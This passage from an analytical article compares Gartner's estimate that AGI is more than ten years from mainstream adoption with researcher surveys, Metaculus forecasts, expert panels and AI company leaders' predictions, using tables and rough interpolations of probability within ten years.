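A model can be strong at mathematics and still unreliable at office work, because a proof checker rejects a wrong proof however confidently the model presents it, and few business tasks have a comparable check. Coding falls between the two. Arnold Gao, a Gartner research vice-president, told 智东西 that AI now writes code faster than people can review it, so companies need a "harness", software that guides and constrains the model. He expects companies to need harnesses less as models improve. This is in tension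 with den Hamer's doubt that bigger models would fix unreliability, though models can also improve without getting bigger.

Gartner's adoption figures show that businesses have been slow to put AI to wide use. Only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, and Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agentic projects by the end of 2027. In a Gartner survey, only 22% had scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach. Money is not the constraint, since Gartner forecasts that AI spending will rise 44% in 2026, according to Kaohoon International's *Gartner Expects Worldwide AI Spending to Total $2.5 Trillion in 2026*. Gartner places AI in the Trough of Disillusionment that same year.

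These numbers are weak evidence of how hard AGI is to build. Gartner attributes the expected cancellations to cost, unclear value and poor risk controls, only some of which comes from faults in the models. The 17% figure is also older than the October summary suggests, because it already appears in Gartner's brochure beside the April chart, along with the finding that 42% of organisations planned to deploy agents within 12 months.

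The figures bear more directly on *D*, though the evidence is mixed. If 17% of organisations had deployed agents within about a year of their first appearance on the Emerging Technologies chart, a new kind of AI can quickly approach Gartner's 20% adoption mark. But reaching that mark is evidently not enough to put a technology on the plateau. According to Digital Today (2026), more than half of the target market had adopted foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, yet none of the 30 technologies on Gartner's 2026 generative AI chart had reached the plateau. Gartner also expects a technology on the plateau to have stabilised over two or three generations and to deliver proven benefits. By that standard, AGI could be in use at most large companies and still be years from what Gartner calls mainstream adoption.

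## How does the estimate compare with the timelines of researchers and forecasters?

Gartner's estimate was close to what AI researchers believed in 2018, and in later surveys they still put most of the probability more than ten years out. Many people who specialise in forecasting AI now expect AGI sooner. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for AGI has been less than ten years away since 2023. The comparison is inexact because these groups forecast when AGI will be invented, while Gartner estimates when it will reach mainstream adoption.

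### Before ChatGPT

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 and received 352 responses, from about a fifth of those contacted. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, and Grace and colleagues averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after 9 years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. Opinions varied widely. The average for respondents with a first degree from Asia reached 50% after 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America.

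A later survey was run in late 2019, within the years when Gartner first charted AGI. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked 296 researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This standard is easier to meet than HLMI, but the median answer was 2060, slightly later than the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues got when they reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method. The 2019 group was much more optimistic than the 2016 group about particular achievements. For example, it expected an AI-written bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 group had expected one by 2059.

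Berruti, Nel and Whiteman (2020), writing for the consulting firm McKinsey, similarly told business readers in *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* that many respected researchers thought AGI was decades away. Their examples run from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2300, to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who in 2017 gave human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance of never arriving. Berruti et al. concluded that even a small chance of AGI within a decade, which Gartner's symbol does not show, was reason enough for executives to follow the field.

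### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace repeated the survey with new colleagues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 738 researchers in summer 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. The median date for HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey, almost the same as six years earlier, and 2047 in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's release. The date for a 10% chance moved less, from 2029 to 2027. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals, but this doesn't explain the change, since researchers from the new venues had similar views to the rest.

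Some respondents were instead asked when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 median is about 70 years later than the same survey's median for HLMI.

Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so those 70 years can't be read as the lag between inventing a technology and adopting it, which would have made the surveys easy to convert into Gartner's terms. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why they aren't. The answers also depended on the format of the question. In 2023, respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year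 put it 34 years away. The combined median of 2047 is therefore quite uncertain, though the fall since 2022 is more credible because the wording stayed the same.

The survey's organisers, AI Impacts, mention a fourth round in 2024 in their *FAQ*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites one result from that round, based on more than 1,000 researchers, but gives no date for HLMI. The median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

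### Metaculus and the expert panels

Metaculus combines the forecasts of volunteers and scores them for accuracy. It has run two questions on AGI since 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks about a single system that can do a handful of tasks, such as the maths section of an American college entrance exam and a difficult video game. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) sets a harder standard, because the system must also withstand two hours of questions from people trying to expose it as a machine, show expertise in many fields, and control a robot well enough to assemble a car from instructions.

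The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* covers the early history of both questions. 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, gives the 2020 figure for the harder question.

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2050 | About 50 years away | The Decoder; 80,000 Hours |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
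| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

By spring 2022, the Metaculus forecast dates for weakly general AI and general AI had both moved about a decade earlier, but most of the change came in the following year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, the date for general AI has moved back and forth within a range of about three years. The date for weakly general AI has moved later, and at one point in 2026 it was June 2028.

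80,000 Hours considers the harder definition both too strict, because robotics lags behind other AI, and too loose, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote office jobs. The forecasters also seem to be people with an unusual interest in AI, which may matter a great deal. In 2022, 33 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political events) gave only a 25% chance by 2048 under the same definition. A year later Samotsvety, a superforecasting group that follows AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to who was answering.

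The most recent large panel expects AGI later than Metaculus forecasters do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047.

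The 2050 date is conditional, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by then is below 50%. Multiplying the figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The institute also asked when a majority of the panel would recognise AGI, which could be some time after a laboratory builds it.

Volunteers in a 2025 survey run by the website AI Digest gave much earlier dates. Their median for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a blog post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The volunteers and the expert panel differ by about two decades on fairly similar definitions, so the choice of forecasters evidently matters at least as much as the choice of definition.

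### Laboratory heads and sceptics

In January 2025, the heads of AI companies were saying that AGI was two to five years away, according to 80,000 Hours. Gartner's undated guide to AGI attributes a date of 2025 to OpenAI's Sam Altman and 2029 to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but it also cites others who think AGI is unlikely before 2050, and perhaps even before 2100.

Several of the boldest claims have already failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts three forecasts from laboratory heads as misses. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code. Even so, predictions have become bolder. In November, experts said that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, according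 to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

Sceptics usually argue about methods and give no date. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to Voss (2026), *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. Gartner gave much the same reason for its estimate. But a researcher who doubts that scaling is enough may still expect AGI soon if they think the other necessary advances will come quickly.

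Voss's October headline refers to a revision that Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, made in January 2026. By April he was moving his forecast earlier instead. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives his median for an "Automated Coder" as mid-2028, changed from late 2029. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This milestone is narrower than AGI and should come earlier.

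Other forecasters followed a similar path. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) covers people who have published at least two dated forecasts. Most moved their forecasts to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, then to later dates during 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date again.

### The moving window

In August 2018, Gartner's estimate of "more than 10 years" meant mainstream adoption no earlier than August 2028. In 2025, the same estimate meant no earlier than 2035. Gartner's earliest date thus moved later by seven years, while the researchers' median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier by 14 years, from 2061 to 2047.

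This sounds like a contradiction, but Gartner's range starts at ten years and most of these medians are much further away than that. What matters is how much probability each group put on the first ten years. For the researcher surveys, a straight line between the two published points gives a rough answer. If the chance of HLMI reaches 10% after *a* years and 50% after *b* years, then

chance within ten years ≈ 10% + 40% × (10 − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

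In 2023, *a* was 4 and *b* was 24, which gives 22%. The same method works for Metaculus, using the median and the upper quartile. For the expert panel, the line runs from zero in 2026 to 20% in 2039. All percentages in this table are interpolations, not figures the forecasters gave.

| Forecast of when AGI or HLMI will exist | Within ten years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | 11% | 89% |
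| Researchers, 2022 | 14% | 86% |
| Researchers, 2023 | 22% | 78% |
| Metaculus (general AI), early 2025 | 65% | 35% |
| Metaculus (general AI), October 2025 | 55% | 45% |
| Metaculus (general AI), mid-2026 | 74% | 26% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 15% | 85% |

The straight-line estimate for 2023 is probably slightly low, because 80,000 Hours puts the researchers' 25% point in the early 2030s, but a difference of a few percentage points would not change the result. Researchers in every survey and the newest expert panel put most of the probability in Gartner's range, while Metaculus forecasters put less than half of it there from 2025 onwards.

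Repeating the estimate each year was also reasonable for anyone who still believed the 2016 curve. That curve gives about a 14% chance of HLMI by August 2028, the end of Gartner's first window. Given that HLMI had not arrived by August 2025, the 2016 curve implies about a 12% chance over the following ten years, and the 2023 curve implies about 22%. Researchers had roughly doubled the chance they gave to HLMI within a decade, but Gartner's symbol was still the best of the four available.

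However, HLMI includes physical work such as surgery and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas Gartner's definition of AGI on the 2025 chart covers cognitive tasks and has no cost condition. Researchers would presumably have given earlier dates for AGI as Gartner defines it, though counting the time needed for adoption would make those dates later.

### Adoption lag or slow updating?

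Gartner's estimate therefore differs mainly from those of the more AI-focused forecasters. Gartner may be forecasting a later event, or it may have updated its estimate too little since ChatGPT's release.

The time needed for adoption is enough to explain the charts. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was June 2033. Even if AGI spread as fast as text messaging, which Gartner's early guide put at two to four years, mainstream adoption would come between mid-2035 and mid-2037, almost entirely outside the 2025 charts' ten-year window. The mid-2026 median of November 2030 is harder to reconcile with Gartner's estimate. At Gartner's "normal" speed of five to eight years, adoption would come in late 2035 at the earliest, just outside the window, but at the fast speed it would come by 2034. Todd, who thinks most forecasters have been too slow, agrees that AI has not yet had large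 effects on GDP or employment, which supports the idea of a substantial lag.

In November 2025, Gartner predicted that AGI will not exist for at least a decade. Metaculus forecasters gave that roughly even odds at the time. Adoption time can't explain this difference, because the prediction is about when AGI will exist. Gartner's unusually strict definition of AGI explains some of it. But Gartner also stated its prediction without a probability, while even the researchers surveyed in 2023, whose views were much closer to Gartner's, gave about a one-in-four chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2035.

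The forecasters who agree with Gartner also have a poor recent record. Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

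The experts were also divided about mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them said in 2025 that AI had an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter said 30%. AI seems to have solved one about a year after they made these forecasts.

If researchers and experts keep underestimating how much AI will progress in the next two years, their dates for AGI are probably too late as well, and their agreement with Gartner is weak support for its estimate. This doesn't necessarily follow, though. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted that year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups disagreed mainly about how far a system that does well on benchmarks still is from one that can replace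 people at work, which we can't tell from benchmark scores alone.

The charts can't show whether Gartner updated its estimate, because a move from 40 years to 12 would have left the symbol unchanged. The November 2025 prediction is better evidence, and it suggests that Gartner gave too little weight to the chance of an early arrival, even if a date after 2035 was a defensible best guess. The prediction also reflected the trend at the time, as Gartner made it late in a year when many forecasters, including Amodei and the Metaculus community, were moving their dates later. A few months afterwards, they began to move them earlier again.
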